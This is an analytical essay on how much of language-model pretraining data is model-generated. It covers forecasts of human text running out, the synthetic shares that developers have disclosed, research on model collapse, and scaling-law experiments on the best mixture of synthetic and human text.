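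The follow-up includes a speculative estimate of the compute needed to generate training data. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current best one, and generates the training data by having the current model reason step by step. Each answer then takes about ten times as much compute but, on Epoch AI's estimate, is as good as one from a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating the dataset takes about as much compute as training on it, so the project needs twice the compute it would with human text. The estimate does not establish whether training on so much generated text would cause model collapse.

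OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less enthusiastic about relying on synthetic data. O'Brien reports that Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had experimented with generating lots of it, but that it would be strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. A quadrillion generated tokens would make up 77% of a dataset that also contained the entire effective stock of human text.

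### From exhaustion to crossover

Epoch AI's forecast alone doesn't imply anything about the crossover, when generated data passes half of training data, because the generated share could still be zero when human text runs out. Linking the two requires an extra assumption. The calculation below extends the paper's model and does not appear in the paper.

The simplest assumption is that developers use the whole effective stock of human text, H, and generate everything beyond it. In a dataset of D tokens, the generated share is then

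1 − H/D

which reaches one half when D = 2H. Datasets that grow 2.4-fold a year double in ln(2)/ln(2.4), or about 0.8 years. If human text runs out in 2028, the crossover comes in late 2028 or 2029, and Epoch AI's 80% range becomes roughly 2027 to 2033.

This calculation counts a second or third reading of a human page as human text. Counting only unique tokens makes the crossover come sooner. If the 300 trillion tokens are 100 trillion read three times, then 100 trillion generated tokens, each read once, are enough to match the unique human text. Datasets would grow by that amount about four months after exhaustion.

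Compute limits how far the generated share can rise as human text runs out. In its follow-up, Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by the end of the decade. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 800 trillion tokens, so the generated share would be about 63%. Reaching 90% would take 3,000 trillion tokens and more than ten times as much compute. Gartner's prediction that synthetic data would completely overshadow real data by 2030 could therefore hardly come true through the exhaustion of human text alone, unless developers heavily overtrain their largest models.

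The crossover could also come later, or never. If only three-quarters of the additional data is generated and the rest is images and video, the generated share reaches half when D = 3H, about 1.3 years after exhaustion. If half or less of the additional data is generated, the share never reaches half. It also never reaches half if developers stop enlarging their datasets before 2H, for example because they put their extra compute into larger models.

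The crossover could also come through replacement, in which developers leave out usable human text because generated text is cheaper or teaches a model more. This is quite plausible for the worst of the usable text, since a page can help a little and still be less useful than a well-made exercise. If developers use only a fraction u of the effective stock, the crossover comes when D = 2uH. If u is one half, that is when human text runs out in Epoch AI's model, although half of the text would still be unused. If u is one quarter, the crossover comes about 0.8 years earlier. If u is one tenth, datasets need to reach only 60 trillion tokens, which takes about two years from 10 trillion at 2.4-fold growth a year.

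If the share includes reinforcement learning, model-generated data can become the majority without developers removing any human text from pretraining. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI suggests that compute could keep growing while the supply of human data grows much more slowly, because models would generate their own data for reasoning training. A developer that pretrained on 20 trillion human tokens and then trained on 25 trillion tokens of rollouts would have passed the crossover by total token count while leaving more than 90% of the effective stock of human text unused.

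## The view that the switch to generated data has begun

In February 2026 Pierre-Carl Langlais of Pleias, a French AI company, and Eric Tramel of Nvidia both argued that pretraining itself was shifting to generated data. Neither tied this shift to human text running out. Langlais made the argument in an essay, *Synthetic Pretraining*, which Tramel drew on in the Berkeley lecture. Tramel ended the lecture by saying that "synthetic pretraining is the way frontier models are built."

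This claim, that generated data has become a standard ingredient, is weaker than a claim that it has become the larger part. In the same lecture, Tramel called synthetic data a multiplier on real data and not yet a replacement for it, and described one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text as the best mixture. A developer who followed that advice would never reach the crossover in pretraining.

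### What collected text does not teach

Human-written web text rarely shows a model how to reason. Abdin and colleagues give the example of a person who begins a maths solution with the final answer. The writer worked out the answer beforehand, perhaps with several corrections, but a model in pretraining has to predict it from the question alone. A generated solution gives the steps in an order a model can follow, because a model produced each token from the ones before it.

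They make a similar point about facts. If a fact appears only in web forums, a model will assign a low probability to it coming up in a conversation with a user, because forum posts and chatbot answers read so differently. Rewriting the fact in the style of a chatbot's answer makes it easier for the model to use.

According to Tramel, Langlais divides generated pretraining data into data that helps a model remember facts, data that teaches reasoning, and data that simulates whole environments in which a model can act. Tramel thought that developers had largely mastered rephrasing facts, were starting to add reasoning, and had barely begun on simulation. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from Pleias and several universities, also argues that web crawls contain little explicit reasoning, and says that many frontier laboratories have therefore begun to make their own datasets with the best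 available models.

Tramel's examples include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025. One model reads a scientific passage and writes a question inspired by it. Another model answers the question and shows its reasoning without seeing the passage, so it cannot copy the answer. Nvidia's researchers made 9 million of these question-and-answer pairs in eight scientific fields. Including them as 4–8% of the training mixture raised scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

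Tramel also cites an experiment on when to introduce such data in training. Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, a fifth of them reasoning examples. After pretraining, it scored about 50% on coding, compared with 41% for the baseline. The gap was wider after reinforcement learning, when the model scored 32% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the baseline scored 13%. Tramel concludes that pretraining data limits what later training can achieve.

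Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a serious counterexample, a trillion-parameter model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human text. Its developers chose not to use text from language models and tried to remove AI-written pages from the data they collected. The model then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without first seeing any reasoning traces, and scored 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The developers argue that imitating another model builds abilities faster but leaves a model less steerable and less robust in long reinforcement-learning runs. Generated reasoning in pretraining may therefore be a useful shortcut that a developer with enough compute can do without. The model still trained on its own rollouts after pretraining, so only the pretraining stage avoided generated data.

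### Why rephrasing reached trillions of tokens

Reasoning examples can teach skills that rarely appear on the web, but Tramel doubts that developers could generate general knowledge this way. Nobody can list everything a model should know, and a model trained on an incomplete list will lack abilities that users expect. Rephrasing web pages avoids this problem because the web already covers those subjects. A small, cheap model can do the rewriting because it only has to change a page's form.

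Tramel's evidence is a comparison of dataset sizes. In the lecture, Tramel puts the Phi models' training text at about 7 billion tokens for Phi-1, 250 billion for Phi-2 and 400 billion for Phi-4, compared with the roughly 10 trillion that frontier models need. Nemotron-CC, a web dataset that Nvidia made in 2024, already had 1.9 trillion generated tokens out of 6.3 trillion. For *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of how to make rephrased data at scale, and for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Tramel gives the amount only as "trillions".

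Some of these numbers are not comparable. Only about 1 billion of Phi-1's 7 billion tokens were synthetic. For its successor, Phi-1.5, the developers picked 20,000 topics and generated roughly 20 billion more tokens of textbook-like text, according to their report, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). That raised the synthetic share to about 78%. Phi-2's 250 billion tokens were a mix of synthetic and web text. The figure for Phi-4 counts each synthetic token once. Its synthetic text reached trillions of tokens only through heavy repetition, which brought it to about 4 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens the model processed.

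"Trillions" of tokens can also be a small share of a model's training data. *It's All Training* reports that Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text, and 2 trillion would be less than 6% of that.

### Ten rephrasings or ten readings

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on its trillion-parameter model, describes how rephrasing works in practice. Because a model may reach its output limit when rewriting a long document in one go, Moonshot's pipeline splits the document into chunks, has a model rewrite them in order with the surrounding text as context, and joins the results. The pipeline uses different prompts to produce different styles and perspectives. A final check compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of its source. For mathematics, the developers turned documents into something like a student's notes and translated good material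 from other languages into English.

The developers then tested whether this was better than training on the same text repeatedly. They trained an early version of the model further on encyclopedia text in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Training text | Readings | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.39% |
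| Ten different rephrasings | 1 each | 28.94% |

The model read roughly the same amount of text each time. The ten rephrasings scored highest, 5.2 points above the original text, and Tramel cites the result as evidence that diversity beats volume. But 3.6 of those points came from a single rephrasing that the model still read ten times. Variety added only 1.6 points, a small difference on one test. In this experiment, rephrasing the text seems to have mattered more than varying the rephrasings.

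Moonshot's developers rephrased each of their other large knowledge collections at most twice, not ten times. They also called it an open research question whether synthetic data can support further scaling, because rewriting can introduce false statements and may not work equally well on every subject. *Kimi K2* reports 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens but not what share of them was generated.

### Models trained only on generated text

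Pleias went much further than rephrasing part of the mixture and generated a whole dataset, SYNTH. *It's All Training* describes how Pleias made its almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller collections. The developers split the articles into segments, and one model wrote about a hundred questions for each segment. Randomly chosen instructions varied the type of question, its difficulty and language, and the kind of person asking. Another model received each question with the original paragraph and a related one from elsewhere in the collection, then wrote out some reasoning and an answer. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to always give one. With added tasks such as arithmetic and translation, the developers turned about 80 million tokens of human text into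 roughly a thousand times as many generated tokens.

The developers trained a series of small models on SYNTH in a single stage, with no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They compared a 600-million-parameter model from this series with otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 16–17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11–14 points higher on open-ended ones, even though the other two had also received some fine-tuning. It scored 4.7 points lower than the similarly sized Qwen3 model on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points lower on open-ended ones. It was trained on 158 billion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3.

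These results support Langlais's complaint about collected text, at least for small models, but they also show a limit that Tramel would expect. The developers tested their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token, on about 600 Wikipedia subjects that SYNTH did not cover. It declined to answer on 67% of them, compared with 20% of subjects it had trained on, and the precision of its remaining answers fell from 82% to 62%. A model with the same number of active parameters, trained on web text, declined on only 7% and kept a precision of 81%. Generating a thousand tokens from each human one does not add facts missing from the source, so a general-purpose model would need many more sources. The developers acknowledge this, and suggest that web text may teach some behaviour they had to engineer by hand, such as when to refuse.

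### Trillions of new documents

By November 2026, Tramel's view that only rephrasing could reach trillions of tokens was out of date. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes six open models, unrelated to Kimi K2, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. The developers trained four of the models on the same 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which were synthetic, and trained the largest on about 15 trillion tokens of a similar mixture.

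Much of that synthetic text was new. For mathematics, the developers started with 250 million problems, over 80% of them generated from templates by computer programs. Two openly available models wrote 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions. One of them then rewrote some of these solutions as study guides and dialogues, adding about 2.1 trillion tokens. Although this last step is technically rephrasing, there was hardly any human text to preserve, because in most cases a program made the problem and a model solved it.

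To produce general documents, the developers built a search engine over nearly a billion web documents and collected about 6 million questions. For each question, a model received the eight most relevant documents and used them to write a new one, such as a legal memorandum, a lesson plan or a plan with a fixed budget. This process produced 1.1 billion documents containing 3.2 trillion tokens. The search results supplied the subjects, so the developers did not have to list everything a model should know.

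The developers worried most about repetition, because a model that writes the same kind of text millions of times often repeats phrases. For example, 73% of the programming tasks the model wrote ended by wishing the reader good luck. To add variety, the developers combined randomly chosen attributes, which gave about 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone. They then measured variety by compressing the text, since repetitive text compresses more. An early version of their general documents compressed noticeably more than natural text, but the final version was close to natural text. They did not check most of the answers because they believed that the rest of a solution is still useful when one step is wrong.

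Ten trillion of 22 trillion tokens is 45%, but the true share is probably higher. The developers based their final mixture on one in which four almost entirely generated categories (mathematical reasoning, code reasoning, instruction data and the general documents) made up 44.8% of the tokens. That is 9.9 trillion tokens, so these categories alone account for the 10 trillion. Another third of the mixture was web text, much of it from later versions of Nemotron-CC. Models had generated about three-quarters of the tokens the developers kept from those versions.

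Generated data would make up half of the whole corpus if only about 1.1 trillion tokens of the web text, or around 15% of it, were generated. If the developers used their web sources in proportion to the amounts they had prepared, just over half of the web text and a little over 60% of the corpus were generated. So if rewritten web pages count as generated, at least one large open model had probably passed the crossover in pretraining by late 2026. That model had come close even if rewritten pages count as human text.

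### The disclosed shares

The table lists what developers have disclosed about generated data, along with figures that Tramel and *It's All Training* give for other developers' models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, is typical of reports that mention generated data but give only a total. An empty cell means the figure is missing.

| Date | Model or dataset | Total tokens | Generated share | Kind of generated data | Stage | Source |
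|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Phi-1.5 | 27 billion, counted once | about 78% | Textbook-like text | Pretraining | *Textbooks Are All You Need II* |
| 2024 | Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 30% | Rephrased web pages | Dataset for pretraining | Tramel |
| Dec 2024 | Phi-4 | 10 trillion | 40%, or 55% with web rewrites | Exercises, discussions, rewrites | Pretraining | Abdin and colleagues |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 trillion | | | Pretraining | *It's All Training* |
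| 2025 | MiniMax | | | Rephrased text | Pretraining | *It's All Training* |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | | Rephrased knowledge and mathematics | Pretraining | *Kimi K2* |
| Dec 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano | | | Science questions with reasoning | Pretraining | Tramel |
| 2026 | Trinity Large | 17 trillion, from a pool of 20 trillion | about 40% of the pool | Rephrased web pages and code | Pretraining | Sirovatka and colleagues |
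| Jun 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | 30 trillion | 0% | None | Pretraining | Microsoft AI |
| Aug 2026 | A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | | Reasoning, agent and knowledge data | Pretraining | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| Sep 2026 | SYNTH | almost 80 billion | 100% | Questions, reasoning and answers | Single stage | *It's All Training* |
| Nov 2026 | K2-Horizon | 22 trillion | about 45%, probably more with web rewrites | Solutions, programming tasks, new documents | Pretraining | *K2-Horizon* |

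The shares do not rise steadily with time. They include 78% in 2023 and, in one case, zero in 2026, and the only two clearly above half belong to small models. However, the models that train on a lot of generated text have become larger. In 2024 a 40% share was unusual even for a model as small as Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. By 2026 two open models of around 400 billion parameters had shares at least that high. This is good evidence that developers now use generated data beyond small experimental models, but it gives little reason to expect the share to reach 90%.

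Results from small models are also an unreliable guide to which data mixture is best for larger ones. *K2-Horizon's* developers compared candidate mixtures using models with 1.5 billion parameters. A mixture with 62% of its tokens in the four generated categories averaged 40.5 points across 13 tests, compared with 36.6 for the web-heavy mixture. When the developers extrapolated to a model with 31 billion parameters, they predicted that the web-heavy mixture would score higher, by 57.4 to 55.1. They trusted the prediction and chose more web text, although the larger model was about 20 times the size of any they had used to fit the prediction.

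Phi-4's developers also limited their use of synthetic data. Abdin and colleagues varied three-quarters of the training mixture and tried filling all of that share with synthetic data. The average score across eight tests rose by 0.8 points, but factual recall fell by 3.0, so they kept web text for its facts. Developers may therefore keep synthetic data below half of the mixture because human text still supplies something they want, even when they could easily generate more.

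The figures also measure different things. The Phi-1.5 figure is a share of unique text, the Phi-4 and K2-Horizon figures are shares of the tokens processed in training, and the Nemotron-CC and Trinity figures are shares of the text available for training. Counting unique tokens instead of processed tokens changes Phi-4's share about threefold.

The most important gap in the evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the generated share of their pretraining data. Tramel's chart of industry practice plots 28 models, including Google's Gemma 3 and the Chinese model GLM-5, by size and training tokens, but does not include a generated share for any of them. The developers who do publish a share are a biased sample, because some want others to reuse their synthetic data, while Microsoft AI presents the absence of such data as a selling point. A company with an ordinary mixture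 has less reason to publish its share.

It is also unclear whether the leading laboratories use a larger or smaller share of generated data than open developers do. Open developers can generate data with other organizations' models, as *K2-Horizon's* developers did with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, whereas a frontier laboratory has to rely mostly on its own. But a frontier laboratory has much more compute for generating data, and its models are better than any that an open developer can download. Tramel's statement about how frontier models are built is therefore plausible regarding the use of generated data, but the disclosed figures are not enough to determine whether such data makes up the larger part.

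### Forecasts with dates

Almost no one who holds this view has given a date. The developers of Phi-1.5 speculated in 2023 that making synthetic datasets would become an important technical skill and a central research topic "in the near future". That has come true, but they did not predict what share of training data would be synthetic. Tramel's lecture gives no years. It describes what developers do "today" and will do "tomorrow", when their pretraining data will include more reasoning and more records of AI agents at work.

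The best-known account with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company trains a new model in January 2027 on large amounts of synthetic data filtered for quality, and also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. Two months later, copies of the model fill three data centres and produce synthetic data day and night. The scenario is mostly about training after pretraining and gives no figure for the share of training data that is generated, so real events could match it closely whether that share was 20% or 90%.

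Forecasting platforms also appear to have no question with terms clear enough to determine when generated data passes half of frontier training. Such a question could cover only developers that publish their data mixtures, and the leading American laboratories currently do not.

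## The view that human text will remain the larger part

Tramel's preference for a mixture that is mostly web text fits a wider view that generated text helps developers get more out of human text but cannot replace it, so the generated share of pretraining data will level off below half. People who hold this view don't need to forecast a date for the crossover in pretraining because they expect it won't happen. Their prediction doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

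The dispute is about quality, specifically how much generated text a training mixture can hold before adding more stops helping. Phi-4's developers kept web text for its facts, but they were choosing data for one small model. Controlled experiments with many mixtures are better evidence on whether a general limit exists.

### One part rephrased, two parts human

The largest set of experiments behind this view comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their human text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote some of these pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English and others as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters from keywords. The researchers trained models on each kind of text alone and on mixtures that were 33% or 67% synthetic.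 They measured loss, or prediction error, on human text without code or mathematics.

Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. But models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5–10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Textbook-style text alone led to notably higher loss than web text. A mixture with 33% textbook-style text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with 67% did not overtake it.

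The researchers then trained about 400 more models to find the best share more precisely. The best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was about 30% in runs of all sizes. The best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. The best share of textbook-style text was often under 5% in small runs and grew with scale, but it generally stayed below the share for rephrased text.

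This is good evidence that a model needs some human text, and that a modest amount of rephrasing brings most of the benefit. It is much weaker evidence that the share of rephrased text must stay below half, because the 33% and 67% mixtures performed about equally well. The finer search also tested no share between 20% and 50% or between 50% and 100%, so the 30% figure is an estimate between tested points, and the search would have missed a peak at 70%.

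The results for larger models give the view somewhat more support. Kang and colleagues found that the 67% mixture was marginally better than the 33% one with more data, but marginally worse with more parameters. K2-Horizon's developers made a similar prediction when they chose a mixture with more web text for their larger models.

### How the value of rewriting runs out

A share could also level off because each new version of a page teaches a model less than the last. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured this with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and up to 16 paraphrases of each document. They fitted the formula

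L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of fresh human tokens and D′ the number of paraphrased ones. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The value of a paraphrased token relative to a fresh one is η, which runs from 0 to 1. As D′ grows, η falls and the total contribution of the paraphrased tokens approaches a ceiling, which is lower for larger models and for models trained on more human text per parameter.

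The table applies the fitted constants to models with 20 human tokens per parameter. The last column shows the generated share at which paraphrases reach 90% of their maximum benefit.

| Parameters | Most that paraphrases can add, as a multiple of the human text | Generated share that gets 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 7.4 | 94% |
| 600 million | 0.7 | 62% |
| 3 billion | 0.09 | 17% |
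| 7 billion | 0.03 | 6% |

Qin and colleagues themselves conclude that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models of about 7 billion parameters or more. If so, a frontier developer should use hardly any paraphrased text. That is a much stronger claim than a ceiling of one third, and it is hard to reconcile with the trillions of rephrased tokens that developers have paid for.

The projection is probably too pessimistic. The two lower rows extrapolate from models no larger than 600 million parameters. The formula also assumes that a paraphrased token is worth at most as much as a fresh human one, so it cannot describe a rewritten page from which a model learns more than from the original. The faster training that Kang and colleagues found suggests that such pages exist, at least when the original is unfiltered web text.

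*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* reports a similar levelling off in mathematics at a larger scale, with the gains from synthetic text fading at around 300 billion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters reaches its best performance at 1 trillion tokens, while one with 3 billion needs 4 trillion. This limit applies to the useful amount of synthetic text in one subject rather than to its share of all training data. But if every subject behaved this way, a developer would need about fifteen of them, at 1 trillion tokens each, to fill half of a 30-trillion-token run.

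### Model collapse

An older argument for keeping plenty of human text is that models deteriorate when they train on each other's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia text, then gave it that text in blocks of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64 after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained a second model on the artificial dataset, used that model to write another, and repeated the process.

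Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model gave a high probability, along with some text that the first model would never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

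Rare content disappears first because a finite sample is more likely to miss it. If one page in ten million is about a particular disease, and each generation of models writes a million pages, there is about a 90% chance that the next dataset won't mention the disease. A model trained only on that dataset can't recover the missing information. Shumailov and colleagues prove that all variety eventually vanishes in simple mathematical versions of this process.

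Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories in two ways. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, loss rose from one generation to the next. When they added the output to everything that came before, loss stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment was really about keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.)

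They also worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Let c be the error of the first model, trained only on real data. After n generations, the error is

- c × n if new data replaces the old
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if it is added to the old

The second expression never exceeds about 1.64c. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. The error grows less with accumulation because the tenth dataset makes up only a tenth of the data when it is added, so its noise has little influence.

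This reply greatly weakens the argument that model collapse will keep human text in the majority. After ten generations the original data is only 10% of the total, yet the error stays within its bound. But the reply doesn't make generated data a good substitute for human data. In the same regression setting, ten times as much real data would cut the error to roughly a tenth of its level with the original data alone, while the mixture that is nine-tenths generated raises it to 1.55 times that level.

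That is a pessimistic case, because nobody filters or checks the generated data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left open how much filtering by people would help, and what would happen if fresh human data arrived in every generation. Their image models deteriorated slowly even when data accumulated, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

Rephrasing is less prone to collapse than the loop in these experiments. A developer who rephrases starts from the human page each time, so a rare subject stays in the data as long as its source is available. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration from rephrased text in a single round of training, though their results for textbook-style text did resemble collapse. There is more reason to worry about AI-written web pages that developers collect unknowingly, since these may have no human source.

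### Results that favour a larger share

For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, varied the synthetic share of a training mixture from 10% to 90%. Every mixture had a higher average score on 12 tests than DCLM, a well-filtered web dataset that scored 13.8. The best scores, about 16.8, came from mixtures that were 60–80% synthetic. The researchers describe their usual 50% as part of the same plateau, so the results are evidence that a synthetic majority does no harm, but only weak evidence that a developer needs one.

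The style of rewriting made a large difference. When half of the mixture was synthetic, pages rewritten as mathematical problems scored 15.3, tables scored 14.8, and Wikipedia-style rewrites scored 13.1, which was below the web baseline. Kang and colleagues relied partly on the Wikipedia style, so the limit they found may be that of a relatively poor kind of rewriting.

A better generator did not clearly raise the limit. Rewrites by a model with 27 billion parameters scored 14.8, while those by a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 15.3. Variety seems to have mattered more than correctness. In one sample, every output from a small model, Qwen 3, contained a complete problem and solution, but in a larger sample 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Another small model, SmolLM2, completed only 68% of its solutions, yet models trained on its data did better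 than those trained on Qwen 3's.

The same experiments also support the idea that generated text multiplies human text. When the researchers replaced half of a set of good web pages with rewritten versions of poor ones, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Rewriting had turned pages that a developer would normally discard into useful training data. But removing all web text from the mixture lowered the score for all four of the new formats, from 14.3 to 12.3 in the worst case. Scores fell mainly on tests of common sense and everyday language. The models clearly benefited from some human text, but it did not need to make up most of the mixture.

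DatologyAI, which sells data curation, obtained large gains with *BeyondWeb*. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 63.7% across 14 tests, 7.1 points more than one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, and 2.6 points more than one trained with Nvidia's best synthetic web data. The lead over RedPajama was 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 7.3 at 3 billion, so it did not shrink as models grew, contrary to what Qin and colleagues' formula suggests. Part of the lead probably came from DatologyAI's careful selection of the pages it rewrote. Its comparisons of synthetic datasets used 40% synthetic text, so they support heavy use of such data but did not test mixes that were mostly synthetic.

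In both cases the rewriting model might have passed on knowledge from its own, larger training set. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, ruled this out by using no outside model to write the data. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of documents, then paired documents on related subjects and trained the model to write one from the other. They had this model write new documents, such as an essay on espresso machines based on a post about San Diego coffee houses, and trained a fresh model on the original and new documents together.

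One model had 10 billion human tokens and a training budget of 200 billion tokens, of which 75 billion, or 37.5%, were synthetic. Its accuracy was 2.3 points higher than that of a model that read the same human text 20 times. A model trained on 200 billion different human tokens beat that same baseline by 5.5 points, so the synthetic text provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much human text. In a run five times as large, synthetic text provided about half of the benefit of having nearly ten times as much human text.

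Generated text helped, but the baseline was easy to beat because it trained on the human text 20 times, far more than a developer would normally choose. The generated share also fell as the experiment grew. After testing different ratios, Yang and colleagues used only 125 billion synthetic tokens out of 1 trillion (12.5%) in the larger run, even though this meant training on the human text 17.5 times. Errors may be one reason for keeping the share low, since about 8.7% of the generated documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the real ones.

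### The best share depends on the test and on scarcity

An experiment from October 2026 explains much of the disagreement. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, fitted a formula that includes the rewritten share, R, and the supply of unique human tokens, T:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

In this formula, D is the total number of training tokens, human and rewritten. E(R), the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, depends on how closely the mixture resembles the test text. F is a penalty for repeating human text and is zero until the run has used the whole supply once.

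When human text was plentiful, the best share depended heavily on the test. On Paloma, a collection of text from 16 mostly human sources, it rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest, and the formula predicts it will stay there. For question answering it levels off at 77%, and for mathematics and code it reaches 100%. Each figure is the best share for the whole mixture if only that test matters, so a developer who cares about all of them has to compromise.

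This fits the earlier results well. Kang and colleagues tested on human prose without code or mathematics and arrived at about 30%. The Hugging Face researchers, whose tests included many questions about facts and reading passages, arrived at 60–80%. A ceiling of a third may therefore be correct for predicting ordinary human writing but too low for much of what people use AI models to do.

The 100% figure calls for caution because the human text in this experiment was a set of educational web pages, while the rewriting model had trained on specialist collections of mathematics and code. Rewriting therefore added knowledge that the web pages lacked. A developer with a good collection of human code would probably gain less from rewriting.

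Roberts and colleagues tested their prediction on four models of 22 billion parameters, trained on 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewritten text. The 32% model had the lowest average loss on Paloma, 0.983 compared with 1.061 for human text alone. This counts against the projection that paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters. But rewriting mostly filled gaps in the human data. About a third of the improvement came from a single source, a collection of computer code, and the 32% model was very slightly worse on C4, a standard set of web pages.

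Even on Paloma, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose when human text was scarce relative to compute. The researchers limited the human text to 5 billion tokens and trained a rewriter of the same size as the final model on that text, adding only a small set of outside examples to teach it how to rewrite. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the best share they tested was 13% when the compute budget allowed three passes over the human text and 71% when it allowed 24. By their cost formula, the 71% run used about 58 billion tokens of rewrites and almost five passes over the human text.

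The view that human text will remain the larger part of training data is reasonable for general text only while developers have enough fresh human pages. Once they would otherwise have to train on the same pages many times, text rewritten by models can become the larger part, because using it is better than repeating pages that often.

### From small models to frontier ones

The table lists the largest run behind each result about the share of model-generated data. The compute figures follow from the reported sizes and, for Yang and colleagues, exclude the compute used to generate text.

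| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 1 billion | 50 billion | 3 × 10^20 | Best near 30% |
| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* | apparently 1.2 billion | 21 billion | 1.5 × 10^20 | Best at 60–80% |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 180 billion | 9 × 10^21 | 40% in comparisons |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^22 | 12.5% |
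| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful text | 22 billion | about 75 billion | 10^22 | Best at 32% on general text |
| Roberts and colleagues, scarce text | 3 billion | about 81 billion | 2 × 10^21 | Best at 71% on general text |

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest run in the table. Small runs can still be useful guides, since Roberts and colleagues predicted the loss of the 22-billion-parameter model to within 1.1% using a formula fitted to much smaller ones. But that model was trained on only three or four tokens per parameter, compared with 40 for Llama 3.1 405B. If Qin and colleagues are right that rewriting loses value as this ratio rises, the best share for a frontier model on general text could be below 32%.

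Researchers also disagree about how the best share of generated text changes with scale. Kang and colleagues expect larger models to tolerate less of it, while Roberts and colleagues found that the best share rises with compute. Part of that rise occurs because rewriting a page takes up a smaller fraction of the compute budget when the model trained on it is larger. Once that fraction is tiny, reducing it further makes little difference, so the rise stops.

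Most of these experiments used rewritten pages, so they are a poor guide to how much newly generated text a large model can use. K2-Horizon is good evidence that a large model can work with a mixture that is probably mostly generated, if rewritten pages count as generated. But its developers did not test whether mostly human text would have worked better at that size.

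## Is human text running out on schedule?

Disclosed training datasets have grown since 2024, but more slowly than Epoch AI projected, and none of those described above comes close to using up the public supply of human text. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would have put the largest dataset at 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and about 58 trillion in 2026. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, half again as many as projected for that year. But the largest of the 2026 datasets, Microsoft AI's 30 trillion tokens for MAI-Thinking-1, is only about half the size projected for 2026. Even Qwen3's dataset is 12% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the effective stock and a little over a third of its low estimate.

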